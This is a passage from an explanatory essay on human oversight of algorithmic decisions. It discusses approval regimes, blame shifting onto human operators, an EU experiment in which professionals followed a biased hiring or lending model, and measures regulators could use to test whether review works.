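Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgment. If it wanted people to work with the algorithm, it would have to test how well they do so together, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring this afterwards. The public or an elected body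 would then have to approve the plan. He compares this to the rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

This shifts much of the scrutiny from individual cases to the whole system, where a fault like the asthma rule is easier to find. One weakness is that Green would usually leave decisions to people until tests show that the algorithm helps. Nobody has to test officials who work without an algorithm in this way, although most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and her colleagues did worse than an algorithm's score. Short laboratory tests can also miss the effects of rare errors or tired reviewers. An agency would learn more from a limited trial with real cases, like the one in Colorado.

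### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They received much of the public blame, although automation had helped to create the situation.

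Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, detectives would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches, and the department's leaders had decided to give them this tool.

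A recommendation can also protect the person making the decision from blame. In Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation seems to have done this for judges who released a defendant. Making reviewers responsible may encourage them to be careful, but Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

### What else review is for

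Some field evidence is more favourable to reviewers, including the study of Allegheny County's hotline workers, which Green acknowledges, and the later Colorado trial. This is evidence that some people can oversee algorithms. But judges and hiring managers did much worse with the same freedom to override them, so these results don't justify a law that assumes human oversight works in general.

Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only purpose of review. *Better Together? Human Oversight as Means to Achieve Fairness in the European AI Act Governance* connects review with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A woman who loses her benefits may want to explain her circumstances to someone who can change the decision and has to answer for it. She may also find it degrading if no person considers her case. These are good reasons to keep people involved even where this makes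 decisions slightly less accurate.

But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim gives the patient no hearing and can't honestly take responsibility for the result. A right to appeal to a person with real authority would serve these purposes better, and would cost less than a quick look at every case. Green objects that an appeal comes after the harm, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to make one. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. So appeals can't replace other checks on whether decisions are right.

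### Professionals who oversee a biased model

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the risks it is supposed to reduce under Article 14. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for a task that involved adding numbers or to receive a loan and decide how much to repay. The applicants were real people who had already done the task or decided how much to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

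About a third of the professionals worked without a model. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, while the generic model led people to discriminate against women and Italians.

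EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination, and may even perpetuate it. Its experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because people followed the ratings so little, the generic model alone would probably have discriminated against women much more than the people who reviewed its advice did. For the same reason, reviewers probably weakened the benefit of the fair model.

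The professionals who followed the generic model may still have noticed its bias. Walter (2023) cites an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people recognise a biased algorithm, but these professionals had already heard about the bias. They also had a financial reason to ignore it, since most would have earned more by always following either model. In later interviews, 13 of them described similar pressures at work. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

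### What a regulator could measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a button for overriding the model, but not that she presses it at the right times. These measures would tell a regulator more:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
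|---|---|---|
| Time per case, and whether the reviewer opened the records | Reviews too short to be genuine | A slow reviewer may still follow every wrong output |
| Share of outputs overridden | Reviewers who approve everything | An accurate model needs few overrides |
| Share of planted errors caught, and of correct outputs overturned | Whether the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad | Planted errors may make her more alert than usual |
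| Independent checks of a random sample of decisions | How often real decisions are wrong | The checkers may share the reviewer's blind spots |
| Outcomes in a randomised trial | Whether review prevents harm | Rare harms need very large trials |

The override rate is the easiest measure of human review to collect, but the riskiest to use as a target. Green notes that European and British guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose a model for yes/no decisions is wrong in 5% of cases, and a regulator expects reviewers to override 10%. To meet that target, even reviewers who caught every error would have to overturn an equal number of correct outputs, leaving accuracy at 95%. Real reviewers would miss some errors, so accuracy would fall.

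Random checks avoid this problem and are practical. A regulator investigating an insurer like Cigna could pick 300 denials at random, including those that patients never appealed, and have independent doctors read the full records. If the doctors judged 60 of the denials wrong, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 25%. The review would take 50 hours at ten minutes a record.
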